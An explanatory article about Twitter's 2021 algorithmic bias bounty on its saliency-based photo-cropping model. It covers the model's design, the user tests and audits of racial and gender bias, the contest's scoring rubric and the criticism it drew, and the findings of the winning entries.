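# Twitter's 2021 algorithmic bias bounty on its image-cropping model

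## How the cropping model worked and what earlier tests had found

Twitter's algorithmic bias bounty was a contest, open from 30 July to 6 August 2021, in which the company paid outsiders to find harms in the machine-learning model that had cropped photos on its service. It was modelled on the bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, but covered biases and related harms in an algorithm instead. Twitter announced the contest in *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) as the industry's first bias bounty. By then users and Twitter's own researchers had put the model through several rounds of tests, and the results were less consistent than the headlines suggested.

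### From eye tracking to a crop

Twitter's timeline previews came in only a few shapes, so the software often had to crop the photos people uploaded. Until 2018 it searched for faces and centred the preview on the most prominent one. In *Smart Auto Cropping of Images*, the post announcing a replacement, Twitter's engineers acknowledged that the old detector often missed faces and sometimes found them where there were none. They switched to a saliency model, which predicts where in an image people will look first.

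Such a model is trained on eye-tracking data. Researchers let people look freely at pictures and record where their eyes rest. For one such dataset, *CAT2000*, Borji and Itti (2015) recorded 120 observers looking at 4,000 images. According to Borji's survey *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (2018), 24 people saw each image for five seconds, and the observers were aged 18 to 27. Jutta Williams was product lead of Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META, unrelated to the company Meta). She complained in Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that nobody had intended such data to be fair: "It's just human eye-tracking."

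In *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning* (2018), Theis, Korshunova and colleagues started from DeepGaze II, an existing network that reuses visual features learned for recognising objects. It combines those features into a single map of the image, blurs the map, and adds a bonus for points near the centre, because viewers tend to look there. It then rescales the values to sum to one, so that each value estimates the probability that a gaze lands on that point. DeepGaze II was too slow for a site that takes in millions of images a day, so the team trained a smaller network to imitate an average of ten large ones and pruned the parts that used a lot of computation but added little accuracy. The resulting model was about ten times as fast. They trained on two gaze datasets, SALICON and MIT1003, and evaluated on a third, CAT2000, though Twitter's later audit lists all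 three as training data.

*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), which reports that audit, also describes how the system cropped each photo. The software laid a grid of points over the image, and the model gave each point a saliency score. The crop was based only on the highest-scoring point, however small its lead over the next, a method called argmax selection. For each preview shape, a separate routine then trimmed either the width or the height, never both, until the photo fit, keeping the chosen point inside the frame. If the scores on the left half of the photo nearly mirrored those on the right, the routine ignored the chosen point and cropped to the centre.

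Other cropping programs add up the scores inside each possible frame and keep the frame with the largest total. Twitter's model used only the highest-scoring point, and much of the later trouble resulted from relying on that one point.

### What users found in September 2020

On 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted a picture on Twitter to complain that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face and had erased him from a video call. On Twitter's mobile app, the preview of the picture showed only Madland. Masters of Media's *Who gets previewed?* (2020) recounts that he swapped the picture's two sides and posted it again, and the preview still showed him.

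The next day, in what he called "a horrible experiment", the programmer Tony Arcieri stacked portraits of Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell in one tall image with a long white gap between them. According to PetaPixel's *Twitter's Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020), the preview showed McConnell whichever man was on top. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, later gave the image's size as 583 pixels wide and 3,000 tall. A 16:9 preview would show only about 328 of those 3,000 rows, so it could not have included both men.

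Many users ran variants of the test. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) treats the episode as an example of how ordinary users can test a system together by posting examples and counterexamples, arguing about causes, and building on one another's findings. They also got Twitter to reopen a question it had thought closed, but they could not show a pattern. Two portraits differ in far more than skin colour. Prabhu and colleagues found that Apple's saliency model put its highest-scoring point in the McConnell image on his red tie. Vice's *Twitter's AI Revealed to Have Racial Bias After a Viral Photo Experiment* reports that the crop favoured Obama only after a user turned both portraits into negatives, which suggests that contrast or colour mattered but does not isolate either. People also share the crops that shock them and rarely post the dull ones, so nobody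 knew how many pairs had gone the other way. Argmax selection gives the same answer every time for the same image, so ten McConnell wins in a row on one image count as a single observation.

Vinay Prabhu, one of the three outside auditors, ran a more controlled test that same weekend. He posted 92 pairs of portraits, each showing a white man and a Black man, from the Chicago Faces Database, a research collection that keeps pose, lighting and expression constant. According to the tweet reproduced in Refinery29's *Twitter Users Call Out Racial Bias In The Platform's Photo Preview Generator* (2020), the crop favoured the white man in 40 pairs and the Black man in 52. If the model had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in four, so the test did not establish a preference in either direction.

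In January 2021 three students in Bern, Hug, Hunziker and Scheuner, repeated the exercise with computer-generated faces. *Twitter apparently fixed their picture cropping* reports that the crop favored the lighter face in 14 of 30 pairs and the darker face in 14, while the result for the other 2 changed with the order of the portraits. The title is stronger than the data justify, because an even split of 28 pairs has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a repaired model from a mildly skewed one.

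### The 2021 audit

Yee and colleagues collected photos of celebrities from Wikidata, the open database linked to Wikipedia, along with the gender and ethnic group recorded there, and named the set WikiCeleb. They translated the ethnic labels into US census categories and dropped the small groups, which left Black women, Black men, white women and white men, with between 213 and 1,348 photos per group. For each of the six possible pairs of groups, they drew one photo at random from each group, joined the two side by side, ran the model, and noted whose photo contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times for each pair of groups.

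The model favoured white women over Black men in 63.5% of pairings, with a margin of error of 1 percentage point. Across all groups, it favoured women by 8 points over an even split and white people by 4, according to the news report *Twitter's image cropping algorithm has slight bias against black people and men*.

The yardstick here is demographic parity, the condition that members of different groups stay in the crop at roughly equal rates. For two groups a and b, the audit counts parity as broken when

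$$\frac{P(R=1\mid A=a)}{P(R=1\mid A=b)} \le 1-\epsilon$$

where R = 1 means that the highest-scoring point falls on the person, A is the person's group, and ε is whatever slack one is willing to allow. A perfectly even model gives 0.5/0.5, or 1. For Black men against white women the ratio is 0.365/0.635, about 0.57. The audit does not fix a value for ε, but it hardly matters for this pair: even a slack of 0.4 would leave it on the wrong side.

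The ±1 covers only the random variation from sampling pairs within the dataset. WikiCeleb consists of celebrities, mostly from the United States and other Western countries, and the 10,000 pairings reuse the same few hundred faces, so a different collection of photos could give a different figure. The audit also counted highest-scoring points rather than finished crops. The two can differ, because the live service would have cropped a nearly symmetric pair at the centre.

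Sample size partly explains why Twitter's own test before launch had found no evidence of bias. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes the same basic design with 200 trials per comparison. The margin of error at that size is about 7 percentage points, which could hide a 4-point lean by race. But an 8-point lean by gender should have shown up more often than not.

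The audit found that the model favoured women, but some news stories got this backwards. An AFP story, published by Inquirer Technology as *Twitter to offer 'bounty' to find algorithmic bias* (2021), reported that Twitter had found males favoured over females. Fortune's *Why Microsoft and Twitter are turning to bug bounties to fix their A.I.* (2021) described a tool that removed women and people of colour to put white men in the centre. AFP's wording resembles the list of users' complaints at the front of the audit, and the reporter may have mistaken the complaints for the findings.

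### How firm the preference for white faces was

Yee and colleagues first joined the photos and had the model score them together. When they instead scored each photo separately and compared the two peak scores, the advantage for women remained. The advantage for white faces shrank among women and reversed among men, with Black men tending to score higher than white men.

A face's score depends on what else is in the picture. The team noticed that most WikiCeleb photos have dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out, and suggested that the model responds to contrast. Prabhu's 92 pairs, on a white background, had leaned the other way, which fits that explanation. The team called the idea speculative and did not examine whether the eye-tracking data itself was a source of the bias. In the 2018 design, the values for each image also sum to one. If the live model kept that step, a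 busy background could lower a face's peak score without any change in the face, so peaks from separate photos would not be directly comparable. Even if it didn't, faces scored one at a time may rank differently when they appear in the same image.

The contrast explanation looks incomplete in light of a study that Prabhu and colleagues finished after the contest had closed. They again used the Chicago portraits, this time to build 3,000 images laid out like the McConnell picture, with one face above another and white space between, and counted which face Twitter's crop kept.

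| Pairing (500 images each) | Face kept more often | Times kept |
|---|---|---|
| Black women and Black men | Black women | 269 |
| White men and Black men | White men | 294 |
| White women and Black men | White women | 448 |
| Black women and white men | Black women | 256 |
| White women and Black women | White women | 409 |
| White women and white men | White women | 351 |

In this test, Twitter's model favoured white women over Black men in nine images out of ten, far above the audit's 63.5%. It also favoured white men over Black men, even though the portraits came from the same database as the 92 pairs and were separated by white space. On the same images, Apple's model favoured the Black face in every mixed pairing. The three auditors warn that changing the height-to-width ratio, the lighting or the background value could overturn the results, and that someone seeking a particular result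 could get almost any selection ratio they wanted. On this evidence, Twitter's model favoured white women over Black men, but the strength of that preference can't be given as a single percentage.

### What argmax selection does to a small difference

Saliency scores for people in the same photo are usually close. Suppose two faces peak at 0.0051 and 0.0050. If the software picked between them at random in proportion to their scores, each would get the crop about half the time. Argmax selection picks the higher-scoring face every time, no matter who uploads the photo, so a 2% difference in score decides every crop. Yee and colleagues call this argmax bias. Because a small number of posts gets most of the sharing on Twitter, they note, one such crop can reach a very large audience. They argued for this effect with an example and left measuring its size for later work.

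The illustration is a picture of several AI researchers from a January 2019 VentureBeat article. Its top and bottom halves scored almost equally, and cropping around the second-best point would have shown the top of the picture instead of the bottom. It is apparently the picture that prompted an earlier complaint about gender. According to Shen and colleagues, a researcher noticed that Twitter's preview had cut off both women's heads. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the experts in the VentureBeat article, later directed the META team and proposed the bounty.

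Random selection would reduce the effect, but the same photo could get a different crop on each upload, and the crop would sometimes show an area with little of interest.

### The dispute over the male gaze

Users had also complained that the model cropped to women's bodies and left out their heads, an automated version of what film theorists call the male gaze. To check, Yee and colleagues sampled 100 photos of men and 100 of women, each tall enough to likely show the whole body and with more than one high-scoring region. The crop missed the head in at most 3 of the 100 photos for each gender. Those crops focused on things like jersey numbers and badges, for both men and women. A smaller check of pictures with exposed skin gave similar results. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* reported that these tests found no evidence of "objectification bias".

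Prabhu and colleagues tested the model on the kind of photo that had drawn complaints. They used 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events, standing in front of backdrops covered in sponsors' logos. In 138 of them, about 41%, the crop landed on the body. The rate ranged from 19% to 79% across albums. Google's cropping tool had trouble with three of the 336 photos, and Apple's with none.

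The two teams mostly agree on the mechanism. Lettering and logos drew the highest score, and in a tall photo lettering often sits at body height. Their figures of 3% and 41% come from different kinds of photos. Prabhu and colleagues chose photos in which the fault was likely, while Yee and colleagues used celebrity portraits in which it was rare, so neither figure estimates how often it happened on Twitter. The red-carpet set contains no men, so it cannot show that women fared worse than men in front of the same backdrop. It does show that a check on 100 photos can miss a failure that is common in one ordinary type of picture. Nobody has explained why Twitter's model in particular fixed on logos. Prabhu lists this as an open question, along with whether compressing a model, as Twitter had done for speed, makes it behave worse on unusual images.

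### The case against parity, and the model's withdrawal

Yee and colleagues thought a better ratio would not have fixed the model, because they were concerned with representational harm, which comes from how a group is depicted or left out rather than from the denial of a job, a loan or another good. Suppose the model crops a photo of a darker-skinned person and a lighter-skinned person to show only one of them. The crop gives that person credit if the two are software engineers, but stigma if they are criminals. A parity count treats both cases the same. The crops to jersey numbers raise a similar problem. Someone scrolling past a picture of a woman with her head cropped out doesn't know what caused the crop, and sees it against a long history of pictures that treat women as bodies.

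The task itself is also open to objection. A saliency model assumes that every photo has a best crop, or at least an acceptable one, and that eye-tracking data can predict it. It also takes the decision away from the person who posted the photo. This objection would hold even if all six pairings had come out at exactly 50%, and no count of crops could refute it, though a reader who sees previews as a minor convenience may not find it persuasive. Yee and colleagues still call parity a useful signal of systematic differences, and they acknowledge that the alternatives have drawbacks: very long or wide photos shrink until they are hard to read, and choosing a focus by hand takes effort. They recommended dropping saliency-based cropping wherever possible.

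Twitter mostly stopped using the model, but it did so in stages, which is why sources disagree on the date. In October 2020 the company promised to rely less on the model. In March 2021 it began testing uncropped previews with a small group of users on iOS and Android, and in May it gave them to everyone on those apps. The Verge's report on the contest results dates the switch-off to March, and Fortune calls the model deactivated. Both overstate the change, which applied only to photos of standard shape in the mobile apps. When the contest opened, The Verge noted that the model was still cropping pictures on desktop. Weeks after the contest ended, a Twitter spokeswoman told Tech Brew that decommissioning the model was "a work in progress", with uncropped photos on twitter.com still to come.

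## How the contest was run and how harms were scored

### From DEF CON to Twitter

Rumman Chowdhury had the idea for a bias bounty at DEF CON, the hacking conference, about three years before Twitter ran one. She had trained as an ethical hacker, and according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* she had seen friends in cybersecurity protect systems faster by paying outsiders to help. She said Twitter was the first place she had worked that was prominent enough to try this with algorithms and ambitious enough to fund it. She interviewed there around October 2020, shortly after users tested the cropping model in public, and liked how the company responded to them. Those users were not paid, and she told The Next Web (2021) that people had done this sort of work for free for years.

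Kyra Yee, the first author of the 2021 audit, wanted outside help for a different reason. She told Tech Brew that the audit was "pretty limited in scope", since it simplified race to Black and white and did not examine other possible problems. She hoped people outside the company would have a formal way to report concerns her team had not thought of.

Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief technology officer, approved the plan. Chowdhury and Jutta Williams also took it to the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, who endorsed it in a tweet. The natural venue was AI Village, a group of hackers and data scientists due to take part in DEF CON in early August 2021. On 16 June the team had a month to get a decision, which left about four weeks to plan and run the contest.

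Much of that time went on paperwork, and Williams handled most of it. The participation agreement had to be open to people from any country. HackerOne, the platform taking the entries, needed a workable contract, and the marketing had to distinguish the contest from Twitter's existing security bounty. Some colleagues worried about trade secrets, but Twitter had already made the cropping code public, so there was little left to protect. Irene Font Peradejordi, a user researcher who had joined a few weeks earlier, was "very confused" by the proposal at first, but after some reading she decided it was a brilliant new way to get feedback from users.

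### Whether it was the first

Two people proposed a bias bounty in 2018, although Chowdhury told Tech Brew that three years before Twitter's contest nobody would have understood what to do with one. In May 2018 the Berkeley law researcher Amit Elazari Bar On called for an "Algorithmic Bug Bounty" in *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*. The argument was mainly legal. People who test a company's algorithms from outside can break US anti-hacking laws, and security researchers had faced the same threat until companies began inviting them by contract to test their systems and paying them. Elazari Bar On expected a similar market for bias to take years, and suggested it might begin with unpaid or invitation-only programmes.

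In August 2018, Rubinovitz argued in *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI* that companies should pay people affected by bias for their reports, because they rarely got enough press coverage to win more than an apology. Each company would decide what counted as bias according to its own values. Rubinovitz also warned of false reports and of companies' reluctance to hire people to sort through them.

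*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, discussed the idea of bias bounties. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), the report listed problems that any such programme would have to solve, beginning with how to match payment to severity. Rubinovitz was one of the report's many co-authors, as was Ariel Herbert-Voss, who later judged Twitter's contest.

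Twitter's contest also had a partial precedent. Rockstar Games, the maker of Grand Theft Auto, had offered $10,000 to anyone who could show a reproducible case of its online game banning a player by mistake. More than a year after the offer began, PortSwigger reported that Rockstar had not yet found evidence of one. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy organisation that studies harm from AI, groups this bounty on the game's cheat-flagging algorithm with Twitter's. Both went beyond security flaws, but Rockstar would have paid for a single wrong ban, without requiring claimants to show that the errors affected one group more than others.

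Because of that difference, Twitter's claim holds in its narrow form. Twitter was the first company known to have run a bias bounty, though others had already published the idea. Kucenko and colleagues searched English-language material for programmes that paid outsiders to report bias in AI, found five, and dated Twitter's as the earliest.

### Rules, prizes and judges

Twitter took entries for a little over a week. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter without attending DEF CON. The company shared the saliency model again, along with the code that generated a crop from the highest-scoring point, and asked entrants to build their own assessment.

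Entrants submitted a written report and a link to the code and any data or images needed to reproduce their finding. In the report, they identified a harm, explained why it mattered, gave their evidence, and proposed a score under the contest's rubric. They could build on the 2021 audit but had to add something substantially new. They could also publish their findings after a set period without asking Twitter, and several put their reports online.

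The contest lasted only a week. Bogdan Kulynych, who won first prize, said in *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms* that future contests should allow more time for a good submission. According to Kucenko and colleagues, later bias bounties with published timetables ran for six weeks to two months.

The launch report in Telangana Today's *Twitter introduces algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) listed the prizes:

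| Award | Prize |
|---|---|
| First place | $3,500 |
| Second place | $1,000 |
| Third place | $500 |
| Most innovative | $1,000 |
| Most generalizable | $1,000 |
| Total | $7,000 |

Rockstar had offered more than any of Twitter's prizes for a report of one wrongful ban. Security bounties usually pay for each new flaw that qualifies, but Twitter offered five fixed prizes, so a sound entry could earn nothing. Scores could determine which entries won, but they did not change the prize amounts.

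Four judges made the final decision on the winners. Herbert-Voss was a research scientist at OpenAI and a co-founder of AI Village. Matt Mitchell was a technology fellow at the Ford Foundation and had founded CryptoHarlem, a cryptography nonprofit. Patrick Hall was principal scientist at bnh.ai, a law firm specialising in AI. Peiter Zatko, a veteran hacker known as Mudge, had been Twitter's head of security since 2020. The announcement stressed that Twitter's information security organisation did not own or run the contest, but with Zatko as a judge, the panel was not independent of the company. The other three judges were outsiders, which limits the problem.

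### The scoring rubric

Chowdhury said in Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* that the rubric was the hardest thing to build. Researchers had written a great deal about types of harm, but her team found very little that separated those harms and assigned each a value. Yee contrasted the task with security, where either you can hack into something or you can't. People disagree, however, about what is harmful and what fairness means. The META team drafted a scheme and consulted Twitter's legal and risk teams and the four judges on it. Rubinovitz had left the definition of bias to the company, and Twitter defined it through this points scheme.

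Scoring started with base points for the type of harm. According to Kucenko and colleagues, denigration, stereotyping and under-representation earned more points than reputational, psychological or economic harm. This ranking was consistent with the team's audit, which had focused mainly on representational harm. It disadvantaged entries such as *Twitter Algorithmic Bias* (cyberqueenmeg, 2021), which argued that poor crops cost small business owners money.

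The rubric also classed each harm as unintentional, if it came from ordinary images posted in good faith, or intentional, if it came from images that someone had doctored to exploit the model. Unintentional harm earned more points. This was a departure from the security bounties on which the contest was based, which are mostly about attackers. It was a sensible change because the cropping tool's known faults had all appeared in everyday use.

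A set of multipliers then adjusted the base points. Two entrants' reports show how this worked in numbers. Anita Verő, in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, tested the model for bias by income, and the GitHub user mattjdavis, in *Language bias in an image cropping algorithm*, tested it for bias between scripts. These are the values they gave themselves, which the judges may have changed:

| Multiplier | What earned more | Income entry | Script entry |
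|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Harm along several axes of identity; greater severity | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Affected users | A larger number of people affected | 1.3, for "all users" | 1.2, for "most users" |
| Likelihood | A harm more likely to happen (unintentional harm only) | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Exploitability | An attack needing less effort and skill (intentional harm only) | none | none |
| Justification | A strong case that the harm matters, and a well-motivated method | 1.0 | 1.25 |
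| Clarity | A conclusive demonstration of the risk | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Creativity | An original approach | unspecified extra | none |

Despite the name, both entrants added the multipliers together before applying them. For an unintentional harm with no creativity bonus, their formula was

$$\text{score} = B \times (D + U + L + J + C)$$

where B is the base points and the letters in brackets stand for damage, affected users, likelihood, justification and clarity. Verő had 63 base points and multipliers adding up to 6.3, for a total of 396.9. Since the two worked separately and used the same sum, the formula was very likely Twitter's.

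Because the multipliers were added together, changing one had little effect on the score. If the script entry had used 1.3 for affected users, as the income entry did, the total in its brackets would have risen from 6.2 to 6.3 and its score by less than 2%. The base points had far more influence. Stereotyping was worth 20 points and reputational harm 8, and no combination of the multipliers in the table could make a purely reputational harm score higher than a stereotyping one.

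### Whether the rubric worked against small groups

Sasha Costanza-Chock, the Algorithmic Justice League's director of research and design, objected to rewarding entries for the number of people affected. Algorithms sometimes do the worst harm to small groups, especially people marginalised in several ways at once. Costanza-Chock, who is trans, pointed out that trans people are a very small share of the population, so the rule would discourage entrants from looking for bias against them.

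Two hypothetical entries about unintentional stereotyping would each be worth 20 base points. Suppose both have the same multipliers for severity, likelihood, argument and clarity, and these add up to 5.0, as in the script entry. An entry that affects nearly everybody on Twitter gets another 1.3 for affected users, so it scores 20 × 6.3, or 126. Neither entrant's report gives the bottom of the scale, but if an entry that affects a small group gets 1.0, the lowest value either entrant used for any multiplier, it scores 20 × 6.0, or 120.

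The small-group entry loses, as Costanza-Chock predicted, but only by 6 points, or less than 5%. If Twitter had multiplied the factors together, the large-group entry would have scored 30% more than the small-group one. Even a multiplier of zero for the small group would have left its entry with 100 points against 126. But because prizes went by rank, even this fairly mild penalty could decide which of two good entries with close scores got paid.

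The rule can be defended in part because a harm to more people is a bigger harm. The rubric also scored severity separately, but a high severity score alone may not have been enough for a grave harm to a few people to win. The script entry's damage value was the average of two figures, apparently one for axes of identity and one for severity. If that was the official method, severity counted for half as much as the number of users. The small-group entry would then need 0.6 more for severity to make up the 0.3 it lost on affected users, which is more than the whole range of multipliers in the table.

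Costanza-Chock praised the rubric's credit for covering several axes of identity. But the more axes an entry combines, the smaller the group it usually describes, so an entrant could gain points for studying disabled women of colour and then lose points because there are fewer of them.

It is hard to say whether any of this changed what people chose to study, because nobody can count the entries they decided against. One prize-winning entry found a bias against people in wheelchairs, so work on a smaller group could still win. The organisers remained concerned about the issue. Yee and Peradejordi later co-wrote *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), a workshop study of queer people's views on bias bounties. Kucenko and colleagues report that one of its themes was how such programmes can neglect queer users because they are a minority.

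### Undefined terms and unexplained weights

In a January 2022 report by Josh Kenway, Camille François and colleagues, the League also asked for clear definitions of the rubric's terms and better reasons for the weights. It criticized Twitter for citing no earlier work on adapting the best practices of bug bounties. These points got less attention than the one about small groups, but judging by the two entries, they mattered more to the scores.

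The script entry shows most clearly how the choice of harm label affected the score. Its author thought the finding could count as erasure, because the crop removes part of a culture, or as "ex-nomination", which means treating one group, here users of the Latin alphabet, as the human norm. The same experiment scored 93 as erasure and 124 as ex-nomination. That increase of a third is several times the penalty for studying a small group.

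The two entrants also disagreed about whether labels could be combined, and the contest had no rule on this. Verő added the points for four labels: 20 each for stereotyping and under-representation, 15 for erasure and 8 for reputational harm. The script entry's author scored one label at a time, a method that would have cut Verő's best score from 396.9 to 126.

The term "affected users" was just as vague. Verő claimed that a bias by income could affect all users, and the other author claimed that a bias against non-Latin scripts affected most users. Both claims are defensible if "affected" means anyone whose photos the model processes, but much less so if it means people the model leaves worse off. How heavily the scoring penalized small groups depended on which meaning the judges had in mind.

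The judges may well have corrected for all this, since an entrant's own grade was only a recommendation. The scores would have shown whether they did, but Twitter did not publish them, even for the winners. Kenway and colleagues called this "a missed opportunity for transparency" and a barrier to anyone who wanted to build on the rubric. Other organisers could copy the categories without being able to see how experienced judges had applied them to a real entry.

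The League still thought the rubric was an advance. Costanza-Chock called Twitter "very thoughtful about the criteria" and particularly liked the points for explaining how a bias would harm a community. To earn full marks, an entrant had to show more than a lopsided set of crops and say who would be hurt and how. In its report, the League credited the contest with "potentially wide-reaching value". Williams had presented the contest as a trial before it opened, saying in *Twitter announces first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* that the team expected to learn "ways to better measure and classify harms".

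### The grading weekend

When Williams went to bed on Friday 6 August, a few hours before the deadline, eight entries had come in. By morning there were four times as many. Kucenko and colleagues say about 25 entrants won nothing, which makes about 30 entrants including the five winners.

Twitter had promised to announce the results at DEF CON on Sunday 8 August, so the team had less than 48 hours to assess the entries. Members of META graded them first, and Williams helped copy everything into a spreadsheet. The entries then went to the judges, who argued over them. One person reading all of them without sleep would have had about an hour and a half for each. That is enough time to follow a report and check its reasoning, but it leaves little time to run the code that the rules required entrants to supply, so the judges probably accepted many of the numbers without checking them.

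The judges disagreed with one another, and members of META favoured entries that were not going to win. So the organisers improvised a new category, honourable mentions, for work that had scored too low under the rubric but whose findings they thought important. This gave recognition to a couple of entrants who would otherwise have had none. By adding the category, the organisers also admitted that the points did not always match their own sense of which harms mattered. The honourable mentions came with no prize money, because the full $7,000 went to the five prizes.

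## What the entries tested and found

Bogdan Kulynych, who won first prize, was a PhD student in security and privacy engineering at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. He compared each face with an altered version of itself, whereas most earlier tests had compared photos of different people. His approach is called a counterfactual test, which changes one feature of an input, holds the rest as fixed as possible, and measures how the model's output changes. His entry came close to changing only one feature at a time but did not fully achieve it.

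### Kulynych's altered faces

Kulynych used StyleGAN2-ADA to make faces that he could alter at will. The program produces realistic portraits of people who do not exist. It is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. As Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues explain in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, one network, the generator, produces images while the other classifies images as real or generated, and the generator improves by learning to produce images that the other misclassifies as real. After training, the generator turns a list of numbers into a face. A small change to the numbers gives a similar face, perhaps a little older or with a narrower chin.

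Kulynych generated a face, ran Twitter's model on the picture, and noted the highest saliency score of any point in it. He then adjusted the face to raise this score, keeping the person's other features much the same, and recorded how the two versions differed. He did this with 16 faces, according to *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* (Halladay, 2022).

Working in this order meant that Kulynych did not have to guess beforehand which features mattered. The 2021 audit had examined only race and gender, and a test built around those categories would have missed the preference for slim faces that he found. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian wins $3,500 for finding algorithmic bias in Twitter's photo-cropping system* quotes his conclusion that the model was biased towards "deeming more salient" people who looked slim and young, with light or warm skin, a smooth complexion and "stereotypically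 feminine facial traits".

The most widely quoted number from the entry is 37%, the share of altered faces in which a particular kind of change went with a higher score. Sims (2021), in *Twitter's image crop algorithm prefers younger, lighter, more feminine faces, study finds*, wrote that the algorithm preferred lighter skin in 37% of cases, which could be misread as a win rate like those in the audit, with darker skin winning the other 63%. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* ties the figure to lighter skin alone, but *Could bug bounties help find biased algorithms* describes a broader category that also includes skin that became warmer, more saturated or higher in contrast. The share of faces that simply got lighter may therefore be smaller than 37%.

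| Change in the higher-scoring version | Share reported | Faces out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lighter, warmer, more saturated or higher in contrast | 37% | 6 |
| More stereotypically feminine | a quarter | 4 |
| Younger | 18% | 3 |
| Slimmer | 18% | 3 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. Each percentage matches a whole number of faces out of 16, rounded down, so the denominator is very probably 16.

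These counts are small, and their strength as evidence depends on how many faces changed the other way. If none did, and changes in either direction were equally likely, six out of six would agree by chance about 3% of the time, four out of four about 12%, and three out of three 25%. Even in this best case, only the result for skin would pass the usual 5% threshold, so the results for age and weight are only suggestive.

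Kulynych altered the faces with a face generator, though the changes resemble what a phone's beauty filter does to a selfie. Twitter's prize citation caused some confusion by saying that Kulynych had shown how "applying beauty filters could game the algorithm's internal scoring model". Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people* accordingly reported that photo beauty filters skewed the scores.

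### What else could have raised the scores

Face generators rarely change one feature at a time. Making a face look more feminine may also smooth the skin, darken the lips or lengthen the hair, because those features tend to occur together in the training photos. Kulynych wrote in the summary that scores rose through "a combination of changes". The test therefore cannot show whether the model favored feminine faces or, for example, dark lips on pale skin.

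Contrast is a plausible explanation. The Twitter researchers who audited the model suspected that dark backgrounds and dark eyes against light skin both played a part, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Lightening a face would increase the contrast between eyes and skin, whatever the background. Kulynych acknowledged that his pictures had different backgrounds and that he could not tell whether these affected the scores. Sims reports that he also acknowledged the method could miss some of the features that raised the model's scores, including the strongest.

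One person judged what had changed in each face, so the results for femininity and age partly reflect that person's idea of what a woman or a young person looks like. Several raters who didn't know which version had scored higher would have been a better check, and with only 16 pairs of pictures, this would have taken little extra work.

The generator is also biased. Maluleke and colleagues had workers label 1,000 portraits from a set of 70,000 commonly used to train such programs. The workers classed 69% as white and 4% as Black, and the researchers found that StyleGAN2-ADA reproduces the mix of faces in its training data. Sixteen faces drawn at random from a generator with that mix would include no Black face about half the time. A common setting that improves picture quality by keeping faces closer to the average reduced the share of Black faces further, at one level from 4% to zero. Kulynych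 may have picked his faces for variety, which would help with the mix but not with how the generator alters them.

That second problem could produce a false result. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, 2023) measured skin colour by hue as well as lightness, and found that common image datasets contain too much light, reddish skin and too little dark, yellowish skin. Generators trained on them have the same bias. If adjusting a face tends to pull it towards the most common faces in the training data, the skin will often become lighter and warmer regardless of which skin the cropping model scores higher. A test could lower the scores as well as raise them, and check whether the skin gets darker when they are lowered. Thong also found biases by lightness and hue in saliency-based cropping itself, which makes Kulynych's result for skin more believable.

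Kulynych scored each face separately and did not put the original and altered faces in one picture to see which the model selected. He wrote that the model's preferences "inherently translate" into under-representation when it crops real photos, but the audit had shown that separate scores can rank people differently from a shared picture. His finding might well have survived a direct test, since argmax selection needs only a tiny lead. A later test of stacked portraits by Prabhu and colleagues supports the part about skin colour and gender, but it did not compare faces by age or weight.

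### White hair, wheelchairs and headscarves

HALT AI, a start-up from the University of Toronto, came second with a test that used pictures containing several faces, which was closer to what the cropping software did. According to ZDNet's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues*, the model almost never gave its highest score to a person with white hair.

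"Almost never" is hard to interpret without knowing how many people were in each picture. Only one person in a photo can have the highest-scoring point, so in a picture of five people, someone the model treats the same as the others would have it only one time in five. ZDNet doesn't report the number of pictures or how many faces were in them.

In a second, more persuasive test, the team, led by engineering professor Parham Aarabi, artificially lightened people's hair. PCMA's *Hackathon Points to More Biases in Twitter Algorithm*, which draws on an NBC News story, reports that the lighter the hair became, the less likely the model was to choose that person. A chance difference between two groups of photos would not easily produce such a steady trend, and the edit leaves the person and pose unchanged.

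The edit isolates hair colour, which is only one sign of age, so a 25-year-old with bleached hair should have lost out in the same way. Kulynych's three younger-looking faces provide a different kind of evidence for the same pattern, and together the two entries make a bias against older people plausible. They also rule out the explanation that the model simply favoured brightness, because lighter skin appeared to help and lighter hair to hurt. Contrast might explain both effects, if pale hair makes the face stand out less, but neither entry established that.

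The wheelchair result has a more obvious mechanism. People in wheelchairs sit lower in the frame than people standing next to them, and HALT AI found that the crop was more likely to leave them out, according to The Register's *Twitter's AI image-crop algo is biased towards people who look younger, skinnier* (2021). The network behind the 2018 design gives a bonus to central points, which may be part of the reason. A child in the front row would face the same disadvantage but would outgrow it, while a wheelchair user is in the lower part of nearly every group photo taken with standing friends. A rule about position can therefore repeatedly disadvantage the same people without the model detecting the wheelchair.

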